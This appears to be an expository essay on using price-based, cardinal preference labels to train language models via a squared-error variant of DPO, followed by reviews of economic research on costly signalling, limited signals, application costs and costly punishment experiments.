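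Labelers may not have cared about some of these differences at all, since the questions weren't their own, and a labeler who doesn't care can still enter a price such as $3. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often don't represent a genuine preference, and that researchers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them.

### From a price to a trained model

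The training method treats each price as a measurement of the reward gap. For each pair, the loss is

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − price)²

Whitfill and Slocum's shortcut, cardinal DPO (CDPO), replaces each reward with the one that DPO reads off the language model:

(β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) − price)²

Here y₁ is the better answer, y₂ is the worse one, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty.

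Every gap is zero at the start of training because the model hasn't changed yet. At that point, DPO weights every pair equally, while CDPO weights each pair in proportion to its price, so a $6 improvement gets three times the weight of a $2 one. CDPO's weight on a pair falls to zero once the gap matches the price. But if a labeler types $600 instead of $6, that pair starts with 100 times the weight it should have.

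Squared error is lowest at the average, which helps when people disagree. In the earlier example, 68% of people preferred A by 1 unit and 32% preferred B by 5. If the two groups stated prices of $1 and $5, the best-fitting gap would be 0.92 in favour of B. This equals the difference in average utility as long as a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Whitfill and Slocum proved that with enough price data, fitting a reward model this way and choosing the available model with the highest score always finds the one the person prefers. The proof has three steps:

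1. If a person's preferences between models are consistent in certain standard ways, each answer has a reward, and the person prefers the model with the higher total expected reward across prompts. This follows from an older theorem about choice under uncertainty, with prompts in place of possible states of the world.
2. If an extra dollar is always worth the same amount of utility, the price of an improvement is proportional to the difference in reward.
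3. Enough accurate prices therefore determine the rewards, apart from changes that don't affect which model is best.

The assumption about money is reasonable for a single small purchase, but each labeler priced about 5,000 pairs on average. If the average price were only $2, each labeler would owe $10,000, or more than 650 hours' pay. Nobody on that wage would pay that much, and a labeler who was charged for each improvement might give up the style ones first and keep the medical ones, which would change the ratios between prices.

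The first step can also fail because prices collected one prompt at a time don't reflect how errors combine. A user who abandons a chatbot after one dangerous answer loses little from a second, so the harm from two errors is less than the sum of the harm from each.

The guarantee doesn't fully extend to CDPO, because the DPO shortcut assumes that the network can produce any combination of answer probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where this assumption fails. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the number to separate those two, and the average reward falls below its starting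 value.

Even with exact prices, CDPO also makes the best answer in the same example less likely if comparisons between the first and third answers are more than four times as common as each of the other two kinds. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but still far fewer than there are possible answers.

### Predicting prices on new pairs

Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the prices contained useful information. They trained models on the prices and on the same data reduced to binary labels, then compared how well the models predicted prices on held-out pairs. Training on prices gave an average squared error 56% lower than training on binary labels.

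This is evidence that the prices weren't just noise. If labelers had typed numbers at random, training a model on them shouldn't have helped it predict new ones. But a habit, such as typing larger numbers for longer answers, would also make prices predictable.

Squared error also penalises a model for using the wrong scale. If the true prices are $1, $2 and $3, a model that predicts gaps of 2, 4 and 6 has the relative strengths right but still has a large error. Binary labels contain no information about dollars, so a model trained on them could match the dollar scale only by chance. A correlation between predicted gaps and prices, like the one Kaufmann and colleagues used for response times, would have been a fairer comparison.

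### Choosing between two models

The most convincing test compared which of two models each method chose with which one the labeler preferred. The models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could read all the answers and say which model was better overall. The same labeler also chose the better answer on each prompt and priced the difference.

Training adjusted only how often the system used the first model instead of the second. In this setup, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the one whose advantages have the higher total price. The experiment therefore tested whether adding up prices predicts people's overall preferences better than counting wins.

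| | CDPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the preferred model, all 401 cases | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Picked the preferred model, 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the second row add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent. Working backwards from the figures gives the number of cases they are based on.

| Outcome | Cases |
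|---|---|
| Methods agreed and were right | 318 |
| Methods agreed and were wrong | 35 |
| Methods disagreed, only CDPO was right | 32 |
| Methods disagreed, only DPO was right | 4 |
| Methods disagreed, labeler was indifferent | 12 |

When the methods disagreed and the labeler had a preference, CDPO was right 32 times out of 36. Such cases made up only 9% of the total, so counting wins was usually good enough. In 39 cases, nearly one in ten, the labeler preferred the model that was worse by their own prices.

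The result may overstate how well prices would work elsewhere. A labeler who has just priced three differences might decide which model is better by adding up the prices, or might want to appear consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a chance result more likely. The standard error of about 1.5 points for CDPO assumes all 401 judgments are independent, but a small group of labelers made them.

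The test doesn't show that money was the right unit. Ratings from 1 to 10 can also be added up, and they might have worked just as well. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found that people's ratings of how much they liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they gave under real incentives, even when nothing depended on the ratings.

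### A simulated run with exact strengths

Whitfill and Slocum then trained language models on simulated labels. They scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback with a reward model they had fine-tuned on CardinalPrefs, which served as the true utility. CDPO received the exact difference between the scores, while DPO received only the winner. Both started from the same version of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023.

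The same reward model scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. CDPO's average improvement over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. The methods performed about equally on pairs where the true difference was small, and CDPO did better as the difference grew.

This shows the value of perfect strength data, which no labeler can supply. CDPO was given the exact numbers later used to score it. DPO had unusually little information about strength, because the simulated labels contained none of the mistakes that real labelers make on close pairs.

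CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum concluded that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if it were so expensive that developers could afford only a tenth as much. The comparison supports a figure closer to a seventh, and only for labels without errors. A useful follow-up would add realistic errors to the simulated prices, such as overstating large differences or ignoring quantity, and measure how much of the advantage remains.

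### Training a chatbot on the real prices

The last experiment used the same training procedure with the labelers' actual prices. Most rows in the table show how often each model favoured the labeler's preferred answer on pairs held out from training.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the labeler's price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
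| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Random guessing would score 50% on every row except the last, so neither model learned much about which answer people preferred. Whitfill and Slocum expected CDPO to get more of the important pairs right and fewer of the unimportant ones, not more pairs overall, and the results in the table fit that expectation.

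The price-weighted row shows CDPO's largest gain on the held-out pairs, but this measure favours CDPO because it uses the same kind of prices that CDPO trained on, from the same few labelers. If one of them habitually typed high prices for a certain kind of answer, CDPO could learn the habit and score well for it. Claude's importance ratings avoid this problem. On that measure, CDPO was 3 points ahead but still slightly below 50%.

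The style result may be based on very few pairs. The two scores match six and five correct answers out of nine, although larger sets could give the same percentages.

On Arena-Hard, CDPO's win rate was about 55% higher than DPO's in relative terms, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so this is about ten extra wins, which could be chance. Whitfill and Slocum gave no standard errors for their benchmark results because they considered such scores unsuitable for significance tests, though NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team did report a margin of error on the same benchmark.

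The results also changed a lot with the drift penalty.

| β | Preferred answer, DPO | Preferred answer, CDPO | Price-weighted, DPO | Price-weighted, CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

CDPO was never worse than DPO in this table, which is encouraging. But its accuracy fell from 65% to 34% as β increased, so β mattered far more than the half-point difference between the methods at β = 0.1. Oddly, both models favoured the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time at the highest β, which suggests unstable training or a small test set.

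General ability hardly changed. The methods scored within half a point of each other on TruthfulQA, MMLU and AGIEval, three benchmarks with objectively correct answers. You would expect this if the prices changed the model's priorities without teaching it new facts.

### Did the prices help, or the new loss?

CDPO differs from DPO by using prices and by replacing the logistic loss with squared error. Unlike DPO's loss, squared error sets a target for each gap, so it could change the results even if the prices were meaningless.

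One way to test whether the prices themselves matter is to keep the squared error but give every pair the same target, as identity preference optimization (IPO) does. Another is to shuffle the prices among the pairs while keeping the winners, much as Kaufmann and colleagues used a random order to check response times. Whitfill and Slocum compared CDPO only with DPO.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's ratings to measure preference strength. One of their three starting models was the same version of Mistral-7B. They tested DPO, IPO and Distilled DPO. Distilled DPO fits reward gaps to rating gaps by squared error, so it has the same form as CDPO.

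The two methods with the highest average win rates combined the choice with the rating gap. The best was a margin loss like Meta's, with a margin proportional to the rating gap, and the second best added DPO's loss and the squared error together. Distilled DPO had a lower average win rate than either, so CDPO may not be the best way to use prices, even if the prices are informative.

The comparison also showed that squared error can be sensitive to training settings. Viano and colleagues got good results from Distilled DPO and IPO only by using a learning rate ten times lower than for most of the other methods. Whitfill and Slocum used the same learning rate for CDPO and DPO, so better tuning might have changed the gap between the two methods in either direction.

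Their noise tests are relevant to prices, which probably reflect annotators' preferences less accurately than GPT-4's ratings reflect its own. They swapped the two answers' ratings in up to 30% of pairs. Performance fell quickly when the margin loss relied heavily on the ratings but barely changed when it relied on them less. In another test, adding ratings for only half of the pairs was still better than ordinary DPO, so a developer might not need a price for every pair.

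### A test with real money

Whitfill and Slocum's study does not show whether the prices would have been better if annotators had paid real money. Adding a way to pay would not be enough to test this, because people who have read both answers already have the better one and have no reason to buy it.

One solution is to sell future answers. Schleef (2026) did something similar with recommendation algorithms. Participants first revealed their preferences, then made choices using personalised recommendations. When they faced a costly choice between two algorithms, their willingness to pay for better recommendations was positive but varied widely. Chatbot users could try two models on a few of their own questions, then bid for a week's access to the one they preferred.

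This gives a price for a whole model, but training needs prices for individual answers. To get these, experimenters could have a user ask a question that matters to them, such as how to appeal a parking fine, and give them the worse of two answers for free. A reviewer would describe what the other answer improves, for example "corrects the deadline", without revealing the correction. The user would then use the BDM mechanism to bid for the better answer from a $10 allowance. To keep the cost down, the experimenters could carry out only one randomly chosen bid per person.

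Other groups would see the same descriptions but give only a choice, a grade, a liking rating or a hypothetical price. The experimenters would spend the same total on each group, including the payments, so real prices would have to be informative enough to make up for the smaller number of labels. They would train a model on each group's data, using the same loss wherever the labels allow it, and another on shuffled prices.

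Users who had not labeled anything would then try the resulting models without knowing which was which and choose one to keep. Their choices would measure success without using anyone's stated prices as weights. Hundreds of labelers would be better than five, because with five, one person's habits can be mistaken for a general property of prices.

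## When does paying to send a signal make it informative?

Paying to send a signal makes it informative when the people who care most are also the most willing to pay. In Indonesia, an application that cost households about $1.70 helped direct aid to poorer families. But a cost alone doesn't guarantee this. In the United States, longer waits and journeys discouraged many disabled people who would have qualified for benefits.

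A signal here is anything a person does that others can see and learn from, such as writing a complaint or clicking a button. The BDM mechanism makes an honest bid the best choice, but most costly feedback comes without such rules. A developer then has to use the sender's situation to work out what the signal shows.

### The sending threshold

A person has a reason to send a signal when the chance p that it changes the outcome, times the value v of the change, exceeds the cost c:

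p × v > c

Suppose a complaint about a chatbot takes one minute to write and has a one in ten chance of causing the developer to make a change. Anyone who sends it must think the change is worth at least ten minutes of their time, since a one in ten chance of a ten-minute benefit is worth one minute. If the developer was going to fix the problem anyway, the complaint has no chance of affecting the outcome, and even a user who cares a great deal has no reason to send it.

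Now suppose the value of the change is spread evenly from 0 to 20 minutes across users. Those who value it above 10 minutes complain, and their average is 15, while the average among those who stay silent is 5. The table shows how these results change when complaining takes a different amount of time.

| Cost of complaining | Share who complain | Average value, complainers | Average value, silent users |
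|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | – |
| 0.5 minutes | 75% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 1.5 minutes | 25% | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 minutes | 0% | – | 10 |

Complaints tell us nothing about preference strength if everyone sends them, as happens when complaining takes no time, or if nobody does, as happens when it takes two minutes. Requiring more time makes a complaint stronger evidence of a strong preference but makes silence weaker evidence of a weak one. In this example, the best requirement is one minute, which splits users in half. Knowing who complained then removes 75% of the variance in values, compared with 56% at half a minute or a minute and a half.

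The p in the formula is the sender's belief about how likely a complaint is to work. A user who thinks complaints work one time in a hundred has to value the change at 100 minutes before spending a minute on one, while a user who thinks they always work needs to value it at only one minute. The developer sees the same complaint from both. People also complain because they are angry or enjoy it. And nobody switches from silence to complaint at an exact value, so a learner needs a noisy version of the rule, in which complaints become more likely as the value rises.

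### From a bound to an amount

Like a sale at a fixed price, the one-minute complaint gives only a lower bound on what the change is worth to the sender. It could be worth 11 minutes, or 20. If people can choose how much to spend, and spending more improves their chances of getting the change, the amount they spend can show how much they value it.

Suppose a user who spends t minutes on a complaint has a √t / 5 chance of success. One minute gives a 20% chance and four minutes give 40%. The user's expected gain is v × √t / 5 − t, which is highest when

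t = (v / 10)²

A user who values the change at 5 minutes spends 15 seconds, one who values it at 10 minutes spends a minute, and one who values it at 20 minutes spends four minutes. The developer can therefore work out how much a user values the change from the time they spend.

Four minutes of writing shows only twice the value of one minute, so a developer who weighted complaints by the minutes spent would wrongly treat the stronger preference as four times the weaker one. The right conversion depends on how much each extra minute improves the user's chances. If extra minutes don't help, nobody spends more than the minimum, and the developer learns only a bound on the strength of each preference.

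### Who has to find the signal worth sending

The economist Michael Spence set out the classic theory of costly signals in 1973. In his model, able job applicants distinguish themselves with credentials that are expensive to obtain and useless except as signals. This works because the credentials are more expensive for less able applicants.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) state the condition in general terms in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. If the receiver wants to give more to people of a higher type, and those people pay less for each increase in the signal, then there is an equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing what they do) in which the signal fully reveals each person's type.

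A signal can reveal how strongly people want something even when sending it takes everyone the same effort, because those who want it more gain more from sending it. Suppose two users, Dina and Tom, want a chatbot changed, and complaints always work. Dina would spend up to 12 minutes to get the change, and Tom up to 4. If the complaint form takes each of them 8 minutes, only Dina fills it in.

Now suppose Dina reads the form's language slowly and needs 15 minutes to fill it out, while Tom needs 3. Only Tom complains, and a developer who reads the complaint as a sign of a strong preference wrongly concludes that Tom's preference is stronger than Dina's. Making the form longer doesn't help, because if it takes twice as long, neither of them complains.

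### Costly truths and costly lies

In biology, Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail reliably signals quality because it is a burden that only a strong bird can bear. Many biologists doubted this handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form. In Grafen's model, males choose how much to advertise and females judge their quality from the advertisement. The advertisement is honest in equilibrium if a small increase in it harms a weak male more than a strong one, which is Spence's condition with survival and offspring in place of money.

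Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom objected in 2001 that honest signals don't have to be costly for the animals that send them. Signals stay honest because lying would cost more than it gains. Számadó has since argued that the handicap principle conflates the cost of sending an honest signal with the cost of lying.

A warranty can be an informative signal even if the manufacturer offering it pays almost nothing. Suppose 1% of a good manufacturer's $30 kettles break, compared with 40% of a bad manufacturer's. Promising to replace broken kettles costs the good manufacturer an average of 30 cents per kettle sold and the bad one $12. If buyers will pay $5 more for a kettle with a warranty, only the good manufacturer gains by offering one, so buyers can infer that kettles with a warranty are good.

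The amount people give up to send a signal doesn't measure how informative it is. A kettle warranty is informative even though it costs an honest seller little, and a developer who weighted feedback only by its cost would ignore signals like this. Preferences are harder to guarantee because buyers discover a false promise about a kettle when it breaks, while a user who says a bad answer was a disaster rarely faces a test of whether it was. One way around this is to charge everyone for giving feedback, including honest users.

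### Words alongside burned money

People who pay to send a signal can usually send free messages too, which economists call cheap talk. They call a payment burned money if it destroys something the sender values without giving it to anyone else. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) studies senders who can use both.

Cheap talk can carry some information even when senders want to exaggerate. Suppose again that values are spread evenly from 0 to 20. A developer wants to give each complaint a priority equal to its value, but every user wants 2 points more than that. If the developer believed whatever number users named, every user would name a number that was too high.

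Users can still convey some information with two words, "minor" for a value below 6 and "serious" for a value above 6. The developer gives minor complaints a priority of 3 and serious ones 13, the average of each range. A user with a value of 6 wants a priority of 8, which is 5 points from both, and so has no preference between the words. Users with lower values prefer "minor" and users with higher values prefer "serious", so nobody gains by using the wrong word. However, the developer learns only which range the value is in.

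Requiring users to burn money can make their messages exact, but it can also leave them worse off than vague messages that cost nothing. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the gap between the priority they want and the one they get. If claiming a value of v requires burning something worth 4v units of loss, every user does best by claiming their true value. The developer then learns each user's exact value, but the users' average loss is 44, compared with about 16 when they use the two free words.

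Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proved a variant that keeps some of its implications. Kartik also proved that free messages can be influential alongside burned money only if they could be influential without it. In the example, if users wanted 5 or more extra points, the words "minor" and "serious" would no longer be credible, and the option to burn money wouldn't change that, though the burned money itself could still be informative.

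### Why signals get worse when more depends on them

People differ in what a signal is supposed to show and in how good they are at producing it. Some website owners, for example, are better than others at getting a page to the top of search results, whatever the page contains. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, from their gaming ability, which affects how easily they can do more. They found that as the stakes rise, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

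Suppose a developer estimates preference strength from the effort users put into feedback. In the simplest version of Frankel and Kartik's model,

effort = natural effort + weight × gaming ability

The weight is how strongly the developer's estimate depends on effort. Suppose that natural effort equals preference strength, and that gaming ability varies between people as much as preference strength does but is unrelated to it. The table gives the average squared error as a multiple of the error from ignoring effort.

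| Weight on effort | Share of variation in effort due to preference | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

If users didn't know that effort counted, effort would match preference strength exactly, and the right weight on effort would be 1. Once users respond to that weight, half of the variation in effort comes from gaming, and the estimates are as inaccurate as if the developer had ignored effort.

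A developer could respond by repeatedly collecting new data and refitting the weight. This process settles at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes the weight. But the error is lowest at 0.59. Refitting to data collected at that weight would raise it to 0.74, so the developer has to commit to a lower weight than the one that best fits the data. Frankel and Kartik proved that in their model the best weight is always closer to zero than any positive weight at which refitting settles.

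Gaming does harm only when some people do it more than others, because the developer can subtract an amount that is the same for everyone.

Higher stakes can make a signal more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test, either to assess their schools or to apply to the country's top universities. The gap between high- and low-income students was wider when university places depended on the test, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. But the scores also better predicted how students did at university. Perhaps students who prepare well for a test also tend to study well later. There is less reason to expect this with preferences, because someone who is good at getting complaints noticed doesn't necessarily care more about the problem.

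### Signals in limited supply

If people have only a few signals, using one on an option means giving up the chance to use it on another, even when signals are free to send. Several job and dating markets limit signals this way, partly because employers and daters don't want to waste time on people who are only mildly interested.

Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each economist looking for a first academic job send a signal of interest to two employers. University departments get applications from more suitable candidates than they can interview. They might not interview a strong candidate they would like to hire, because that candidate may have better options elsewhere. A signal should make the interview look more worthwhile.

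An earlier study by Coles and colleagues found that candidates were more likely to get interviews where they had sent signals. Lee and Niederle (2014), in *Propose with a rose?*, call this evidence suggestive because it came from a small group who chose to answer a survey. Coles and colleagues also didn't know everywhere the candidates had applied or how good the candidates were. Candidates might have signalled to departments that were likely to interview them anyway.

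Lee and Niederle ran an experiment to avoid these problems. In 2008, 613 people took part in two online dating events in South Korea. They had five days to send up to ten proposals for a date, and could attach a virtual rose to a proposal to show special interest. A random 20% of participants got eight roses, and everyone else got two. Recipients then had four days to accept up to ten proposals.

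Recipients accepted 295 of 1,921 proposals. Lee and Niederle compared proposals to the same recipient, adjusting for the sender's age, location and desirability. They measured desirability with an index the dating company used for its own matching. Attaching a rose to a proposal raised its chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 20%.

Senders may have saved their roses for proposals that would have succeeded anyway. To address this, Lee and Niederle estimated the effect using only the differences in rose use that came from the random allocation. That estimate was 4.1 points but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Other results are consistent with the first estimate, however. Women with eight roses had an average of 0.71 proposals accepted, compared with 0.38 for women with two.

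The effect of a rose was 7.8 points for recipients in the middle desirability group and about zero for the most desirable 30%, who may already have assumed that senders were keen.

A limited signal is harder to interpret because the sender may gain more by using it on an option other than their favorite. The signal's value to the sender is p × v, where p is the increase in the chance of getting an option and v is how much the sender values that option. Suppose a candidate values job A at 100 and job B at 60. A signal would raise the chance of getting A from 1% to 2%, and the chance of getting B from 20% to 40%. The signal is worth 1 if the candidate sends it to A and 12 if they send it to B. The American Economic Association similarly tells candidates that the signals "should not be thought of as indicating your top two choices".

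If a developer gave each chatbot user five "strong" votes a week, users who understood the system would use them where they expected to change something, and not on serious problems they thought were hopeless or already certain to be fixed. The votes would rank problems by how much users cared about them only if a vote were equally likely to make a difference on each one.

Many people don't plan carefully how to use a limited supply of signals. In the dating experiment, 32% of men and 69% of women sent proposals without roses while they still had roses left, so a recipient couldn't conclude from a missing rose that the sender was less interested. About 30% of all roses went to the most desirable group, where they had no effect. The experiment measured how recipients responded to roses, not whether the senders who used them cared more.

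A signal is also less informative when the sender uses it more often. If a sender attaches roses to two of ten proposals, a rose carries 2.3 bits of information and a missing rose carries 0.3. If the sender attaches roses to eight of ten, a rose carries 0.3 bits and a missing rose carries 2.3. This may explain why participants who had eight roses themselves, and probably assumed that others did too, responded to getting a rose about as much as participants who had two roses did.

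Applicants for medical residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States, can also send a limited number of signals to the programmes they apply to. Each specialty sets the limit, and orthopaedic surgery has allowed as many as 30. If an applicant signalled 30 of 40 programmes, the ten that got no signal would learn more about the applicant's interest than the 30 that did.

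### Application costs as a screen

Governments sometimes make people queue for aid, hoping that only those who need it will bother. This depends on Spence's condition, which here requires that queuing cost a rich person more than a poor person. It should, because the rich person could earn more in that time.

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Targeting*, tested this with the Indonesian government in 400 villages. The aid programme paid poor families an average of $130 a year for six years. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, officials listed households that might be poor, visited them, and enrolled those that passed a test based on about 30 questions on things like their roof and whether they owned a motorbike. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site and queue to take the same test.

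Poorer households were much more likely to apply. Among the very poor, 61% applied, compared with 39% in the middle of the range and 10% of the richest. Aid recipients in the villages with applications spent 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages. When the team compared villages within the same area, the gap was only 11% and not statistically significant. With a larger sample of recipients, the gap was 18–19% and significant whether or not the comparison was within areas.

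Requiring an application also didn't shut out the very poor. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received aid in the villages with applications, compared with 7% in villages with the usual system.

Making people travel farther to apply didn't improve the selection. Villages were randomly assigned registration sites either about 0.3 km or about 1.8 km from people's homes. The closer sites increased the share of households that applied by 5.8 percentage points, but Alatas and colleagues found no evidence that they changed the mix of rich and poor applicants. One reason they considered is that richer people can take a bus while poorer people walk, so an extra kilometre may be a greater burden for the poor.

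They concluded that most of the screening came from p in the sending rule rather than from c. Richer households expected to fail the test. A middle-range household had a 3.6% chance of passing, for an expected benefit of about $28 over six years, before discounting for the wait. The poorest households had a chance of up to about 40%, for an expected benefit of up to about $310.

Even $28 is far more than the average application cost of $1.70 in time and travel. To explain why so many households didn't apply, the team's fitted model includes an extra, unmeasured cost of applying, which averaged about $8 and could be psychological. A developer who measured only the time and money spent giving feedback would miss costs like this.

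Households knew the Indonesian programme could check applicants' eligibility. A chatbot developer usually can't check how much a user cares, so users with mild preferences have less reason to withhold feedback.

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite for disability benefits in the United States. They studied 118 closings of the government offices that help people apply. These offices don't decide who qualifies, so a closing made applying harder without changing the medical rules. Deshpande and Li compared areas where the nearest office closed with areas where it closed several years later.

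Applications fell by 10%, while the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The closings therefore discouraged people who would have qualified more than people who wouldn't. There were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones per postal area per quarter, which suggests that about four in five of the missing applicants would have received benefits, compared with about half of all applicants before the closings.

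The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings before they applied. Applying was difficult for them because they had to handle complicated forms and medical records, even if their hourly wages were low and they gave up little income to do it.

Driving to the nearest open office took about 10 minutes longer, and waits there grew by about 5 minutes. Deshpande and Li calculated that people on the verge of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour. They attributed 54% of the drop in applications to crowding at the remaining offices, 4% to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices.

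Making feedback harder to send could have the same result. Users who struggle with a feedback form may be the ones a chatbot serves worst, and the developer could mistake their silence for satisfaction.

### A costly "not interested" click

A small cost can also help users whose everyday behaviour misrepresents what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. She can decide whether to start listening, but once she starts, she listens to the singer for longer than to calm music. An app that tries to maximise listening time will therefore keep playing the singer.

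Suppose each session of calm music is worth 1 to her, and each session of the singer is worth 0.8 but lasts twice as long. Most other users like the singer, so the app plays the singer unless she shows that her taste is different. Without a button, she can show this only by refusing to listen.

If she refuses once, she loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 in every later session. Whether this is worthwhile depends on γ, the value to her of a reward in the next session as a fraction of its value now. Always listening to the singer is worth 0.8 / (1 − γ), and refusing once and then getting calm music is worth γ / (1 − γ), so refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this threshold into a horizon of 1 / (1 − γ) = 5 steps, which is roughly how far ahead she has to look.

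Now add a "not interested" button that costs her 0.1 to click. The click tells the app at once what kind of user she is, so she doesn't have to refuse the singer completely. She only has to listen to the singer less than half the time, because calm music then gives the app more listening time, even though each session is half as long. Her first step is now worth almost 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 instead of nothing. The click is worthwhile if

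0.3 + γ / (1 − γ) > 0.8 / (1 − γ)

This requires γ above 0.71, a horizon of 3.5 steps. A user who looks four steps ahead would therefore get calm music with the button but would keep getting the singer without it.

In this example, the horizon with the button is 3 + 5c steps, where c is the cost of the click. As the cost approaches zero, the horizon falls to 3. At a cost of 0.4, the horizon is back to 5 and the button no longer helps. This theoretical result assumes that users know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the app has an accurate model of how each kind of user behaves.

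The formula also shows that the button helps because it separates what she tells the app from what she listens to, not because it is costly. Users who want the singer have no reason to click "not interested", even if clicking is free, so clicks are reliable without a cost. But if the app also used the clicks to decide what to play to everyone else, fans of a rival singer could gain by clicking "not interested" on songs they had no strong feelings about, and a small cost would discourage some of them.

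## What does costly punishment reveal about the punisher?

People will pay to punish strangers even when they can't gain anything by it. They buy more punishment for worse behaviour and less when the price goes up, so the amount they pay partly reflects how strongly they disapprove. But people also pay because they dislike being worse off, want to look trustworthy, or tend to punish almost everyone, and someone who pays nothing may still disapprove.

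Under the sending rule from the previous section, nobody should pay for a signal that can't change anything. Punishment experiments study people who do.

### Paying to punish a free rider

In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which pays out to everyone. In one version, three players have $10 each, and every dollar in the pot pays each of them 60 cents. A contributed dollar earns the group $1.80 but returns only 60 cents to the player who gave it.

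If all three contribute everything, each ends up with $18, compared with $10 if nobody contributes. But if two contribute everything and the third contributes nothing, the contributors get $12 each and the free rider gets $22. When people play repeatedly, contributions usually fall.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter added a second stage to the public goods game, where players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to cut their earnings. In their 2002 experiment, each unit a player spent on punishment cut the target's earnings by three. About 84% of participants punished at least once, and in most cases an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell sharply when they couldn't.

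Fehr and Gächter changed the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. This ruled out the possibility that players punished a free rider to get better treatment from that person later. A player who cared only about money would then never pay to punish. Economists took the payments players made as evidence that people want free riders to lose money, just as buying a notebook is evidence of wanting it.

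### What people buy at different prices

An angry person might punish without thinking about the cost, and the amount paid would then reveal little. Anderson and Putterman (2006), in *Do non-strategic sanctions obey the law of demand?*, tested whether people buy less punishment when it costs more. They had 216 participants play the three-person game above for five rounds, always with new partners. In each round, a random draw set the price of removing a dollar from another player at between $0 and $1.20.

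The table shows the average for each potential target, including the many cases where players removed nothing. The last column is the price times the amount removed.

| Price of removing $1 | Average amount removed | Average amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| Free | More than $3 | 0 |
| 5 cents | $1.95 | 10 cents |
| 10 cents | $1.62 | 16 cents |
| 60 cents | $0.49 | 29 cents |
| $1.20 | $0.38 | 46 cents |

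As the price of punishment rose, people did less damage but spent more money. A developer therefore can't measure their disapproval from either amount without also knowing the price.

With several prices, the developer can estimate what the punishment was worth to them. Players removed 38 cents even at $1.20 per dollar, so that part was worth at least 46 cents to them. They removed another 11 cents when the price fell to 60 cents per dollar, another $1.13 when it fell to 10 cents, and another 33 cents when it fell to 5 cents. Valuing each part at the price that was just low enough to sell it gives

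0.38 × $1.20 + 0.11 × $0.60 + 1.13 × $0.10 + 0.33 × $0.05 = $0.65

Removing $1.95 was therefore worth at least 65 cents to the average player, who paid only 10 cents for it. The estimate is rough because it combines groups that faced different ranges of prices.

### Does the punishment fit the offence?

Players punished more when the target had contributed less, but the punishment grew more slowly than the shortfall. Anderson and Putterman estimated that, at a price of 30 cents, the average player would remove 43 cents from someone who contributed $2 less than the others' average, and 73 cents, or 70% more, from someone who contributed $4 less.

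The same estimates give a different answer if you hold the punishment fixed and compare the prices people would pay. Players would remove 50 cents from someone $2.70 below the average if the price was 10 cents, and from someone $5.20 below if the price was 60 cents. An offence about twice as large made people willing to pay six times as much. Both measures put the offences in the right order, but they give different estimates of how much worse one was than the other.

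Charging players to punish didn't clearly make punishment a better guide to the offence. When punishment was free, players still mostly targeted free riders, even though they could have removed money at random without losing anything. The expected punishment rose from $3.26 to $4.58 as the shortfall grew from $2 to $4.

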